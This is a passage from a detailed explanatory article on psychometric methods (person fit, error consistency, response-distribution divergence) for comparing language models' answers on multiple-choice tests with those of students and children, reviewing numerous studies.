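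Zeinfeld and colleagues accept that this may explain some of their results. If so, the results would be less useful for finding faulty questions, but no less useful for finding out whether students and chatbots know the same things. "Equal ability" would also mean only an equal number of right answers. The more DIF a test has, the less reason there is to think that a matched student and chatbot are equally able.

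### Chatbots without matching students

Matching also requires people and models with similar scores. Zeinfeld and colleagues removed students whose rest scores fell outside the chatbots' range, which avoids comparing chatbots with much weaker students. But the comparison still rests on little data at scores where one group has few members. For example, few chatbots may score between the peaks of the two generations. For the Mantel-Haenszel analysis, the researchers also combined rest scores into at most four levels, so students and chatbots at the same level could still differ in ability.

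This problem grows as models improve. On the relativity test, for instance, the only students comparable to Gemini 3 Flash are the few who got almost everything right, and they may be atypical in other ways. When the groups barely overlap, a logistic regression still produces an estimate, but only by extending each group's curve into a range where that group has little or no data. In that case, it is better to report the raw facilities and say that a matched comparison isn't possible.

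### Six chatbots are not 120 people

The significance tests treat every answer sheet as if it came from a different, independent test-taker. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating repeated runs of one model this way exaggerates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends methods that account for the grouping of runs within models.

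Suppose four of six chatbots always solve an item and the other two always fail it, so its facility is 67%. The standard error would be about 5 percentage points with 96 independent test-takers, but it is about 19 points with six chatbots, however many times each one takes the test.

The placebo runs don't check for this either, because the 60 people in each run were separate individuals. Zeinfeld and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the older chatbots, but that left just three. A simple further check would be to leave out one chatbot at a time and see which items are still flagged. If removing one chatbot means an item is no longer flagged, the difference may be specific to that chatbot rather than common to chatbots in general.

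## Comparing individual patterns of right and wrong answers

Two other measures need only one answer sheet from a model, so researchers don't have to treat repeated runs of a chatbot as a group of test-takers. Person fit compares the sheet with the order of difficulty of the questions for people, while error consistency compares it with another test-taker's sheet.

### Two patterns with the same score

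If five items have difficulties for people of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, a test-taker who solves only the three easiest has the pattern 11100, and one who solves only the three hardest has the pattern 00111. Both score 3. Under the Rasch model, the total score is a sufficient statistic for ability, so both also get the same ability estimate, about 0.59. Someone with that ability has a 93% chance of solving the easiest item and chances of 83%, 64%, 40% and 20% on the others, in order of difficulty.

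As with the earlier two-item test, the ratio between the probabilities of two patterns with the same score depends only on the difficulties of the solved items. These add up to −3 for the first pattern and 3 for the second:

P(11100) / P(00111) = exp(3 − (−3)) = exp(6) ≈ 403

There are ten ways to get three of the five items right. Among people who fit the model and score 3, 56% should produce 11100, but only about one in 720 should produce 00111. Someone with the second pattern may have copied the answers to the hard items, or the items may have a different order of difficulty for that person.

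Person-fit statistics measure how unusual a pattern is in this sense. Their uses include detecting fraud in educational tests and finding careless answers to surveys, according to *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026), a paper on the statistical theory behind them.

### Guttman errors

The simplest person-fit statistic counts Guttman errors, named after the sociologist Louis Guttman, who described the ideal pattern in 1944. A test-taker makes one Guttman error for every pair of items in which they solve the harder one and miss the easier one. If items are ordered from easiest to hardest and 1 marks a correct answer, the pattern 11100 has no Guttman errors, while 00111 has six, because each of its three solved items is harder than both missed ones.

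The largest possible number of Guttman errors is the number of right answers times the number of wrong ones. On a 22-item test, someone with 11 right answers can make up to 121 errors, while someone with 21 right answers can make at most 21. Raw counts are therefore hard to compare between test-takers with different scores. A normalised version, G*, divides the count by its maximum, so G* is 0 for 11100 and 1 for 00111.

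Neither count depends on how far apart two items are in difficulty. Missing an item of difficulty −2 while solving one of difficulty 2 counts as one error, and so does a reversal between two items of nearly equal difficulty. A statistic called U3 gives more weight to larger reversals and ranges from 0 for the ideal pattern to 1 for its reverse.

### Infit and outfit

Infit and outfit use the model's probabilities instead of just the order of the items. Both start with the squared difference, for each item, between the answer (1 or 0) and the probability of a right answer. Outfit divides each squared difference by its expected value and averages the results. Infit divides the sum of the squared differences by the sum of their expected values, which gives less weight to items that are far too easy or far too hard for the test-taker. Both have an expected value of 1 and no upper limit (*Measuring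 student understanding in quantum computing*, 2026).

| Answers | Guttman errors | Infit | Outfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11100 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 01110 | 3 | 1.71 | 3.17 |
| 00111 | 6 | 3.23 | 4.88 |

In the middle pattern, the most unexpected answer is the miss on the easiest item, which accounts for 84% of the outfit value but only 61% of the infit value. One careless slip can therefore make an otherwise normal answer sheet look very unusual when measured by outfit. Song and Hong (2026) preferred infit for this reason in *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*

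Infit values well below 1 mean that the answers are more predictable than the model expects, because real people usually get a few hard items right and a few easy ones wrong. Song and Hong use limits of 0.70 and 1.30 for items, adding up the differences over many respondents. These limits would be useless for one person on a five-item test, where more than half of the people who score 3 would have an infit of 0.43.

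Choosing a cut-off is a general problem in person fit. One of the most popular statistics, l_z, standardises the logarithm of the pattern's probability. Its value is 1.0 for 11100 and −4.4 for 00111. On a normal curve, a value that low would occur about once in 200,000 cases, but 00111 should occur in about one in 720 people with a score of 3. A longer test would reduce this error but not remove it. As *Simplicity Above Elegance* recounts, Snijders showed in 2001 that l_z does not follow the standard normal curve when ability is estimated. It is safer to take the cut-off from simulated sheets, or from the sheets of people known to have worked alone.

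### ChatGPT on chemistry exams

*Identifying Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use on Multiple-Choice, General Chemistry Exams* (Sorenson and Hanson, 2024) was an early attempt to recognise a chatbot by its pattern of answers. It used 20 university exams in general chemistry. The students' answers covered five semesters, and the researchers put nearly 1,000 questions to ChatGPT (Florida State University, *New FSU research shows statistical analysis can detect when ChatGPT is used*, 2024). ChatGPT always got some questions right and always got others wrong, so its overall score looked like a student's.

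Average score, estimated ability and the ordinary outfit statistic were not enough to pick out the ChatGPT answer sheets. Sorenson and Hanson therefore fixed the ability scale using questions with high success rates, then refitted the Rasch model. ChatGPT then stood out much more clearly, both on a standardised form of outfit and in how far its ability estimate was displaced. The two-step method works when success on one set of questions poorly predicts success on the rest.

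When the threshold was low enough to catch every ChatGPT sheet, the method wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of students on most of the exams. The university's announcement quotes Hanson as describing the false-positive rate as almost zero, but a rate just under 10% would be a serious problem. In a class of 200 where 10 students hand in ChatGPT's answers, the method would flag all 10, along with up to 19 who did nothing wrong. Sorenson suggests using it to support a teacher's existing suspicion, which is a better use than screening a whole class. An exam on which a student looked up only a few answers would also be harder to detect than one ChatGPT completed entirely.

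### Three chatbots among students

*Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2025) applied person-fit statistics to three chatbots, ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each chatbot took two tests 20 times each: the chemistry test from the earlier comparison of students and chatbots, and a set of 20 quantitative questions from a university entrance exam. The researchers mixed one chatbot's 20 answer sheets with those of 380 people, so that the chatbot's sheets made up 5% of the total. For every sheet, they calculated G (the number of Guttman errors), G*, U3 and a standardised version of U3.

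All four statistics were higher for each of the three chatbots than for people on both tests. By a rough calculation from the published test statistics, a randomly chosen chatbot answer sheet was more unusual than a randomly chosen student's in about 94% to nearly 100% of comparisons on the chemistry test and 79% to 89% on the entrance exam, depending on the chatbot and the statistic. The groups differ clearly, but they overlap too much to justify accusing an individual examinee on this evidence.

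The chatbots also differed from one another, so there was no single chatbot pattern to look for. ChatGPT was the most distinctive on the chemistry test, and Gemini was the most distinctive on the entrance exam.

When Strugatski and Alexandron reduced the number of people until chatbots made up 10% of the group, nearly all the differences remained significant. At 25%, with 20 chatbot answer sheets and 60 people, most were no longer significant. They explain that an unusual pattern stops being unusual when many examinees share it. The order of difficulty came from the mixed group, so the chatbots' answers helped to define what counted as normal. Having fewer people also makes any real difference harder to detect. An exam board could keep chatbots' answers from affecting the order of difficulty by taking it from an earlier, supervised exam.

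A student's answers can also show misfit for innocent reasons. Strugatski and Alexandron mention learning disabilities, and a student who missed a month of lessons might fail several easy questions on one topic. A person-fit statistic doesn't distinguish these cases from answers produced by a chatbot.

Person fit has a clear advantage over a correlation of difficulties for comparing knowledge, because it can assess a single model. The correlation needs a whole population of models and describes only that population. If nine of ten models tend to miss the same items as pupils and the tenth tends to miss the items pupils find easy, the pooled difficulties may still correlate well with the pupils'. Person fit can identify the tenth model from its answers to one test.

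### Person fit for newer models

These statistics are less informative when a model answers nearly every item correctly. A perfect answer sheet can't contain a Guttman error. With 21 of 22 items right, the number of Guttman errors depends on which item is wrong, ranging from 0 if it is the hardest to 21 if it is the easiest. A perfect score is not evidence of AI use either, because a well-prepared student can also get everything right, as *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) points out. That paper instead proposes slightly altering the pictures in exam questions to steer AI assistants towards wrong options chosen in advance.

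Little published evidence shows how well person fit separates people from models released in 2025 and 2026. Zeinfeld and colleagues compared students with chatbots, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but they tested individual items rather than whole answer sheets. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applies a person-fit statistic to language models' answers to medical questions. Weaker models were more likely to have anomalous patterns. But the question difficulties came from the models' own answers, so a good fit means that a model resembles other models and doesn't show whether it resembles doctors or students.

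Song and Hong did use a human scale, but it measured self-reported skills rather than knowledge. They calibrated 14 questions about using computers and phones on 6,245 Korean adults, then had gpt-oss-120b answer as 1,300 personas with matching demographics. On the human scale, 12 of the 14 items had an infit below 0.70, which means the simulated people's answers were too predictable. A search for only high infit values, which indicate overly surprising answers like those of the chatbots in the cheating studies, would have missed this.

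### Error consistency

Two test-takers can be equally unusual by person fit and still get completely different items wrong. Error consistency compares them directly. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced the measure to find out whether image-recognition programs make mistakes on the same pictures as people. They adapted Cohen's kappa, a 1960 statistic for agreement between two raters:

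kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items on which both test-takers are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is what their accuracies would produce if their errors were unrelated:

expected agreement = accuracy 1 × accuracy 2 + (1 − accuracy 1) × (1 − accuracy 2)

Suppose two test-takers each get 80% of a 100-item test right. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68.

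| Errors in common, out of 20 each | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

Chance alone would produce agreement on more than two thirds of the items, so agreement on 80% is less impressive than it sounds. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) offer a more intuitive way to read kappa when two test-takers are equally accurate. Kappa is the share of results that one would have to copy from the other to reach their level of agreement, while answering the rest independently at the same accuracy. A kappa of 0.375 corresponds to copying three results in eight.

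In the earlier classes of specialists and generalists, half of the pupils solve each item, so all the items are equally difficult and a correlation of their difficulties can't be computed. Person fit can't distinguish the pupils either, because when all items are equally hard, every pattern with the same score is equally likely. Kappa does show the differences, because it is 1 for two fraction specialists, −1 for a fraction specialist and a geometry specialist, and 0 for any specialist and any generalist.

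### Pictures that people and programs misjudge

In the largest experiment that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, ten people and a set of image classifiers each judged 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair.

| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people, on average | 0.331 |
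| AlexNet and people | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and people | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and people | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S was a newer program than AlexNet, which dates from 2012. Its developers had presented it as the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. By this measure, it was no closer to people than AlexNet was, and it made nearly the same mistakes as ResNet-50, a standard classifier.

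Large gains in accuracy have not clearly made models' errors more like people's. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested vision models on pictures with new kinds of distortion, such as mosaics and stickers, and collected 11,400 judgments from 19 people. The best models matched or beat the best people in accuracy, but error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, much as it had for older models and other pictures. The researchers concluded that the models had become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

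Differences between individual models are less certain. Klein and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for an earlier comparison of 52 models with people. They confirmed that people agree more with one another than models do with people, but the intervals of neighbouring models overlapped. Even with 400 pictures, a 95% interval for one pair was about 0.2 wide, and they recommend using at least 1,000 pictures. Since the width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of items, a 22-item school test would give an interval about 0.85 wide. Comparing two answer sheets from such a test can therefore reveal only extreme agreement or disagreement.

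### The human-human comparison

No fixed value of kappa counts as human-like. On the 500 document questions, people and Gemini 3 Pro were each right about 82% of the time. On 107 of those questions, one was right and the other wrong, so the observed agreement was 0.79 and kappa was about 0.28. Whether that is low depends on the kappa between two people answering the same questions.

*AlphaDiana* (2026) shows why agreement between a model and people should be compared with agreement among people, although its task was labelling rather than answering test questions. Two people and GPT-5.6 Sol read records of AI agents at work and marked which of 17 kinds of error each contained. Kappa was 0.54 between the model and the people, and 0.47 between the two people. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the model agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, even though 0.54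 looks mediocre on its own.

Kappa between people is above zero partly because some items are harder for everybody. For example, two people of ability 0.59 might separately take a long test with equal numbers of items at the five difficulties used above. Each has a 93% chance of solving the easiest items and a 20% chance of solving the hardest. Both average 60%, so their expected agreement is 52%, but they will agree on about 67% of items because both tend to solve the easy ones and miss the hard ones. That gives a kappa of 0.31, even though the two people share only the order of difficulty.

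So kappa partly measures the same thing as the correlation of difficulties. To measure agreement beyond that, one can replace the usual expected agreement with the agreement predicted from each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty. The adjusted kappa would be zero in this example, but it would still be 1 for two fraction specialists.

### How accuracy limits kappa

Geirhos and colleagues designed error consistency, measured by kappa, to be separate from accuracy, but a difference in accuracy still limits how high kappa can be. When two test-takers have different accuracies, one must get some items right that the other gets wrong. In one of the 2020 experiments, people recognised 75% of silhouettes and the programs 54% on average. For a pair with those accuracies, kappa can't exceed 0.56, even if the program missed every picture that the person missed. Two people are usually closer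 in accuracy, so their kappa can be higher.

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, reanalysed the original experiment on line drawings. They found that kappa was low where the accuracy gap between people and programs was large, and they attribute the low agreement at least partly to that gap.

The limit is severe for today's strongest models. On the relativity test, the students averaged 61.5% and Gemini 3 Flash 97%. Kappa between a student and a model with those scores can't exceed about 0.09. Kappa is exactly 0 if only one test-taker makes mistakes, however many, and undefined if neither makes any.

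When a strong model's results differ from people's, it is mainly because the model solves items that people miss. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a comparison on 200 Dutch word puzzles, Aya Expanse 32B solved 18% of the puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong and 47% of those that all three got right. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong. Each of these successes lowers its agreement with people, even if the few puzzles it still fails are ones that people also find hard. Reporting the model's accuracy at each level of human success is therefore more informative here than kappa.

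Klein and colleagues propose choosing items that people get right half the time. Kappa then equals the share of results that the model would have to copy from people, whatever the model's own accuracy. This makes kappa easier to interpret, but high accuracy still limits how large it can be. A model that is right 95% of the time can't have copied more than a tenth of its results from someone who is right half the time, so kappa can be at most 0.1. For practical experiments, they suggest an accuracy of around 75% and advise against anything above 90%. Few existing school tests would meet that condition for current models.

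### Shared habits of answering

Kappa can also be high for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Suppose two models always choose option A on a four-option test, and A is correct for a quarter of the items. They are right and wrong on the same items, so kappa is 1, even though their answers don't depend on the questions.

Qian and colleagues found a version of this problem in the image experiments. The programs originally sorted pictures into 1,000 narrow classes, and Geirhos and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the classes within each of the 16 broad categories. This averaging made different programs favour the same categories. When Qian and colleagues replaced it with a classifier trained on the broad categories, the extremely high agreement between programs largely disappeared.

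Their alternative, decision variable correlation, uses internal activity instead of final choices. For each picture, they estimate how strongly a network or a brain leans towards one category over another, and then correlate these leanings. The result isn't affected by response bias, which shifts the point at which an observer switches from one answer to the other. Recordings from two macaque monkeys correlated at 0.57 with each other, and the 43 standard networks correlated with the monkeys at 0.29 on average. The gap between brains and networks therefore also appears with this measure, although the evidence comes from only two animals. Researchers have no such recordings of pupils taking school tests, so they have to reduce response bias through the design of the test.

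### Similar errors and different methods

Even a high kappa that survives these checks doesn't prove that two test-takers work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that follow different steps but always produce the same list. They call similar errors necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies. A pupil and a model might both miss a question with a confusing diagram, the pupil because of a misconception about physics and the model because it misread an arrow. Checking whether they chose the same wrong option would be a stricter comparison.

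The condition is necessary only if errors are systematic. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each item correctly, independently on every run, two runs use the same program in the same way, but their errors overlap only by chance and kappa is about 0. This kind of chance variation can be large. In *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), five models chose between two options about invented words, three times per item. In the baseline conditions, GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times on only 32% to 36% of the items, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin.

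A low kappa between a person and a model may mean only that the model's answers vary from run to run. Calculating kappa between two runs of the same model shows how much this randomness limits agreement. If kappa is 0.9 between the two runs but 0.1 between each run and people with similar accuracy, randomness can't explain the difference. If kappa between the runs is only 0.15, a single run is weak evidence of which items the model can reliably solve.

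## Comparing which wrong answers are chosen

Kappa, person fit and the correlation of item difficulties are all calculated from answers marked 1 or 0, so they treat all wrong answers to a question as the same. A multiple-choice question usually has several wrong options, called distractors, and good test writers build them around particular mistakes. *FoundationalASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of American pupils' answers to mathematics problems, gives the example of adding 1/2 and 1/3. A pupil who answers 2/5 instead of 5/6 has probably added the numerators and the denominators separately, a common misconception, while the answer 1/5 is harder to explain.

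Suppose 60% of a group of pupils and 60% of a model population choose the correct answer, 5/6, but the remaining pupils all choose 2/5 and the remaining models all choose 1/5. Both groups have the same accuracy on this question, and the same could be true of every question in the test. Yet many of the pupils share a false belief about fractions that the models lack. A teacher who planned a lesson from the models' answers would prepare for a mistake the pupils don't make.

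Researchers compare mistakes using response distributions. A group's response distribution for a question is the share of the group that chooses each option. For a single model, it is the probability the model gives each option, or the share of repeated runs in which the model chooses it. Some wrong answers are guesses rather than beliefs, but guessing would spread wrong answers roughly evenly, so a wrong option that is much more popular than the others suggests that people share a mistake.

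### Kullback-Leibler divergence

The usual measure of the difference between two response distributions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all options of people's share × ln(people's share / model's share)

The divergence between the two distributions is 0 if they are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. In this invented example, the model and the baseline both have exactly the right facility, but the model confuses the most popular distractor with the least popular one, while the baseline spreads the errors evenly across the distractors.

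| Option | People | Model | Model's contribution | Baseline | Baseline's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 60% | 60% | 0 | 60% | 0 |
| B | 25% | 5% | 0.40 | 13.3% | 0.16 |
| C | 10% | 10% | 0 | 13.3% | −0.03 |
| D | 5% | 25% | −0.08 | 13.3% | −0.05 |
| Divergence | | | 0.32 | | 0.08 |

The baseline contains no information about which mistakes people make, yet its divergence is only a quarter of the model's. Placing high probability on the wrong distractor is therefore worse than spreading probability evenly across the distractors. Giving 25% to every option, including the correct one, would produce a divergence of 0.35, so the model's perfect facility gives it almost no advantage.

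The divergence can be split into two parts:

divergence = divergence between right and wrong + people's error rate × divergence among the distractors

In the example, the first part is 0 and the distractors account for the whole 0.32. Suppose another model gives the correct option 85% and divides the remaining 15% among the distractors in the same proportions as people do. Its divergence is 0.18, more than twice the baseline's, and all of it comes from the first part. A high divergence is therefore not enough to show that a model differs from people in which wrong answers it favors.

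Two samples of people also differ by chance. With 50 people and four options, the expected divergence between the sample's shares and the whole population's is about 0.03 nats. Comparing people with other people is therefore as useful here as it is for correlations. *DevBench* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024) includes such a comparison for a grammar task in which 514 children aged 11 and 12 were asked to choose the picture that matched a sentence. Two random halves of the children had a divergence of only 0.028. After the researchers adjusted each model's confidence to fit the children's answers as well as possible, the best of nine models had a divergence of 0.576. An untrained model had 0.908.

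### A baseline that few models beat

Säuberli and colleagues measured this divergence for 18 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 549 NAEP questions on reading, US history and economics, and 504 reading questions from Cambridge exams for learners of English. They applied temperature scaling to make the models less confident, then used each model's probabilities for the letters A to D as its response distribution.

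Temperature scaling raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives four options 97%, 2%, 0.8% and 0.2%, a temperature of 3 changes these to about 62%, 17%, 13% and 8%, which look more like the answers of a divided class. The order of the options stays the same, so if the wrong answer pupils choose most often is the option with 0.2%, no temperature can move it ahead of the others. Säuberli and colleagues also fitted one temperature to a whole set of questions, such as fourth-grade reading, so they could not correct the model's confidence on individual questions.

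The researchers compared the models with an equal-distractor baseline, which gives the correct option the same probability on every question and divides the rest equally among the distractors. They fitted this probability to the human answers too. The value that minimises the average divergence is the group's average facility, so the baseline uses only which options are correct and how well people do on average. It contains no information about which questions are hard or which distractors are tempting.

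Even with the temperature tuned to favour them, only a few very large models did significantly better than this baseline, and only on the easiest set of Cambridge questions (level B1). On one NAEP question, for example, many pupils chose a wrong answer to which the smallest Qwen model gave almost no probability.

Säuberli and colleagues conclude that the models poorly represent how popular each distractor is. This is probably true, but the comparison with the baseline doesn't prove it, because a model can also do worse than the baseline by misjudging which questions are hard. The correlations between the share of people who answered a question correctly and the probability the models gave to the correct option suggest that the models made this mistake too. These correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across models on the B1 questions and were generally weaker on the others.

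A second analysis compared the probabilities models gave to correct answers with the expected success of a person of average ability. On some fourth-grade history questions, the correlations were significantly negative, so the models with these correlations tended to be more confident in the correct answer when the question was harder for pupils. The proportions of people who answered each question correctly had correlations close to 1 with the same expected values, which rules out noisy human data as the main explanation.

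Larger models had lower divergences after temperature scaling, but their correlations with facility were not clearly higher. This is possible because larger models more often rank the correct option first, which avoids large errors on questions that most people can answer. That lowers the average divergence, even if the model is no better at predicting which questions people find harder.

### How often models make the most common mistake

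A simpler comparison is to take only the questions a model gets wrong and check whether it chose the students' most common wrong answer. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) did this in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* for 3,202 four-option questions in six subject areas, from mathematics to the humanities. At least 50 students had answered each question, and on average 60.5% answered correctly.

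The researchers tested Qwen and Llama models in two formats. In the letter format, the prompt contained the question and all its options, and the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the letters. In the text format, the prompt contained only the question, and they compared the model's probabilities for the text of each answer. A model choosing at random among the three distractors would pick the students' most common wrong answer a third of the time.

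| Model | Wrong answers, letter format | Students' most common mistake, letter format | Students' most common mistake, text format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 1,781 | 51.6% | 39.0% |
| Llama 8B | 1,259 | 51.4% | 43.1% |
| Llama 70B | 747 | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Qwen 72B | 435 | 59.3% | 42.6% |

All of these models therefore make the most common mistake more often than expected by chance, although the difference is much smaller in the text format. In the letter format, the much larger Qwen 72B makes a quarter as many errors as Qwen 0.5B, but its match rate is only 8 points higher. This difference is hard to interpret because each model's rate comes from a different set of questions. The questions that the largest model still gets wrong may be those with one especially tempting wrong answer.

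A model whose errors followed the students' distribution exactly would still match their most common wrong answer less than 100% of the time. In an example from Liu and colleagues, 30% of students choose distractor B, 20% choose C and 15% choose D. B accounts for 46% of these wrong answers, so the model would choose it in 46% of its errors. Liu and colleagues don't report the corresponding average for their real questions, so it isn't clear whether 59% is too low, too high or about right.

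The study also includes an alignment score, which gives partial credit for less common mistakes. The score is the popularity of the model's wrong answer divided by the popularity of the students' most common wrong answer. In the same example, a model that chooses C scores 20/30, or 0.67. The average scores in the letter format, between 0.73 and 0.80, need a comparison with random choice before they can be judged high, because a model that picked B, C and D equally often in the example would average 0.72.

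### How a good match can go with a poor divergence

The match rates are compatible with the weak divergence results because a match requires only that the model choose the same distractor as people, while a low divergence requires roughly the right probability for every option.

Suppose people's answers to every question divide as in the earlier example, with 60% for the correct option and 25%, 10% and 5% for the distractors. A model also gives 60% to the correct option on every question, but it gives 30% to one distractor and 5% to each of the other two. The distractor with 30% is people's most common wrong answer on 59% of questions, their second most common on 25% and their third on 16%, much like Qwen 72B's errors. The model's divergence is only 0.02 when that distractor is people's most common wrong answer, but about 0.29 when it is their second and 0.38 when it is their third. The average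 is 0.15, almost twice the equal-distractor baseline.

The same model would do better if it were less confident. Giving 18% to its preferred distractor and 11% to each of the others would lower its average divergence to 0.067, slightly below the baseline's 0.079. So even with well-chosen probabilities, a match rate of 59% improves on the baseline by only about 15% in this example. Misjudging the questions' facilities could easily cancel that gain.

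The two measures also cover different questions. Qwen 72B's match rate covers only the 14% of questions it got wrong in the letter format, whereas a divergence averages over all questions, including those on which a model is confidently right. Liu and colleagues also compared the models' probabilities for distractors with students' choices without restricting the comparison to the models' errors. For models of 7 billion parameters or more, the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.37 in the letter format and 0.13 to 0.18 in the text format. These modest correlations are closer to what Säuberli and colleagues' results would suggest.

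*Take Out Your Calculators* shows that language models can predict how often pupils get a question wrong without reliably predicting which wrong answer they choose. The models simulated classes of pupils answering 631 NAEP mathematics questions. For a combination of the best models, the proportion of simulated pupils who answered each question correctly correlated with the proportion of real pupils who did so at 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. However, the simulated pupils' most common wrong answer matched the real pupils' on only about 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. The paper gives the chance rate as 25% for four-option questions, but choosing at random among the three wrong options would produce a match 33% of the time, so the weakest results are no better than chance. A test developer could use such a simulation to rank questions by difficulty,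 but not to check whether the wrong options work as distractors.

### Asking models about students' mistakes

Models might know which mistakes are common without making them. Worden and colleagues tested this by giving four models 236 mathematics questions, with the correct answer marked, and asking which wrong option students chose most often. The best model was right 47.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% for random choice, while GPT-OSS-120B performed at chance. Some questions had as few as ten responses, so students' most common mistake was sometimes uncertain.

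The models did worse when asked for the least common wrong answer. Three of the four scored below chance, and the lowest was right 20.5% of the time. A model that recognises a famous misconception may therefore still misjudge how common the other wrong answers are, and a response distribution depends on all of them.

Predicting one student's mistake was harder still. Worden and colleagues gave the models a student's record of at least 50 earlier problems and asked for the student's exact answer to a new one, which could be multiple-choice or open. The models correctly predicted only 4% to 14% of the wrong answers. In one problem, for instance, a spice mix used 3/4 of a cup of chili powder per batch, and the student had to work out how many batches 9 cups would make. The student wrote 27 instead of 12, perhaps by multiplying by 3 and forgetting to divide by 4.

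The strongest models may make no mistakes to compare. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin (2026) gave 13 models 60 questions about what short programs do, and seven models answered them all correctly. Yeltekin then described a misconception to each model and told it to answer as someone who held it. One such misconception is that a program always evaluates both halves of an "and" condition, even when the first half is false. Claude Opus 5 chose the matching wrong answer 96.7% of the time. Qwen3-coder, which specialises in programming, did so only 45% of the time and otherwise usually gave the correct answer.

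A strong model can therefore produce a particular mistake on request. But to reproduce a class's response distribution this way, a researcher would also need to know how many students hold each misconception. Another model wrote the questions Yeltekin used, and Yeltekin had no student answers to them, so the experiment doesn't test whether this method can reproduce a class's distribution.

Models that make mistakes often repeat the same one. On the relativity test, GPT-5.2 without reasoning chose option E for the liquid on a frictionless slope in 93% of its runs. On the version with friction, the models' errors were mostly concentrated on one option, while students' errors were spread over several. Tufino and colleagues see this as a structural difference between models' errors and students'. But repeated runs of one model are not equivalent to a group of students, and a single student with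 a firm misconception would also repeat the same mistake. Checking whether the model's repeated mistake is also the students' most common one is more informative.

### Children and models compared at three levels

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of this kind. It covers 1,547 children aged 5 to 12, of whom 1,020 lived in Colombia, 339 in Germany and 188 in Canada. The children gave about 309,000 answers on six tasks: mathematics, vocabulary, understanding sentences, completing patterns of shapes (matrix reasoning), recognising rotated shapes (mental rotation) and judging what characters in a story believe or feel (theory of mind).

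The researchers gave the same tasks to 22 vision-language models, which can process both pictures and text. These ranged from SmolVLM 2, with 256 million parameters, to GPT 5.3 and two Gemini models. Each model answered every item at least ten times, with the options in varying order. The study reached a different verdict at each of three levels:

| Level | What the researchers compared | Agreement |
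|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Average accuracy on each of the six tasks | Moderate, and higher for larger models |
| Items | How easy each item was, within a task | Mostly positive but small correlations |
| Errors | Response distributions, grouped by children's ability | Varied by task and model size |

At the task level, even the commercial models agreed with children significantly less than two random halves of the children agreed with each other. Tan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models' high scores in vocabulary and very low scores in mental rotation, where every model was roughly at chance. With only six tasks, one or two unusual results can change the correlation considerably.

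The test adapted to each child, so more able children saw harder items. To account for this, the researchers estimated the items' difficulties with item response models, then correlated them with the language models' accuracies. The low correlations reflect differences between kinds of question. In mathematics, children were relatively better than the language models at addition and finding missing numbers, but relatively worse at multiplication and fractions. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics item correctly, so the researchers couldn't calculate a correlation for them.

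Comparisons of errors also have to account for ability, because weak and strong test-takers may choose different wrong answers. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, found strong evidence of this among 189 language models. Their statistical model gives each answer option a curve showing how its appeal changes with ability. It also estimates each language model's general confidence separately, so that a cautious one doesn't appear less able. Ranking the language models using only their wrong answers produced nearly the same order as using all their answers, with a rank correlation of 0.943. This suggests that their mistakes are systematic, but the study included no people, so it doesn't show that people make the same mistakes.

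Tan and colleagues therefore divided the children into bands of similar ability and calculated each model's divergence from each band. In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, larger models were closer to more able children, and the smallest models were closer to less able children, who were often younger. In vocabulary and matrix reasoning, divergence depended more on the model and was mostly similar across bands. In mental rotation, divergence was fairly low for all models and bands.

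The divergences don't establish the researchers' conclusion that small models can match the errors of less able children, because they also reflect differences in accuracy. Suppose a model gives each of four options a probability of 25%. Its divergence from a group of children who are right 40% of the time and spread their errors evenly is about 0.05, but its divergence from a group who are right 95% of the time is 1.1. A model that guesses would therefore appear to match the less able children, even though it shares none of their misconceptions.

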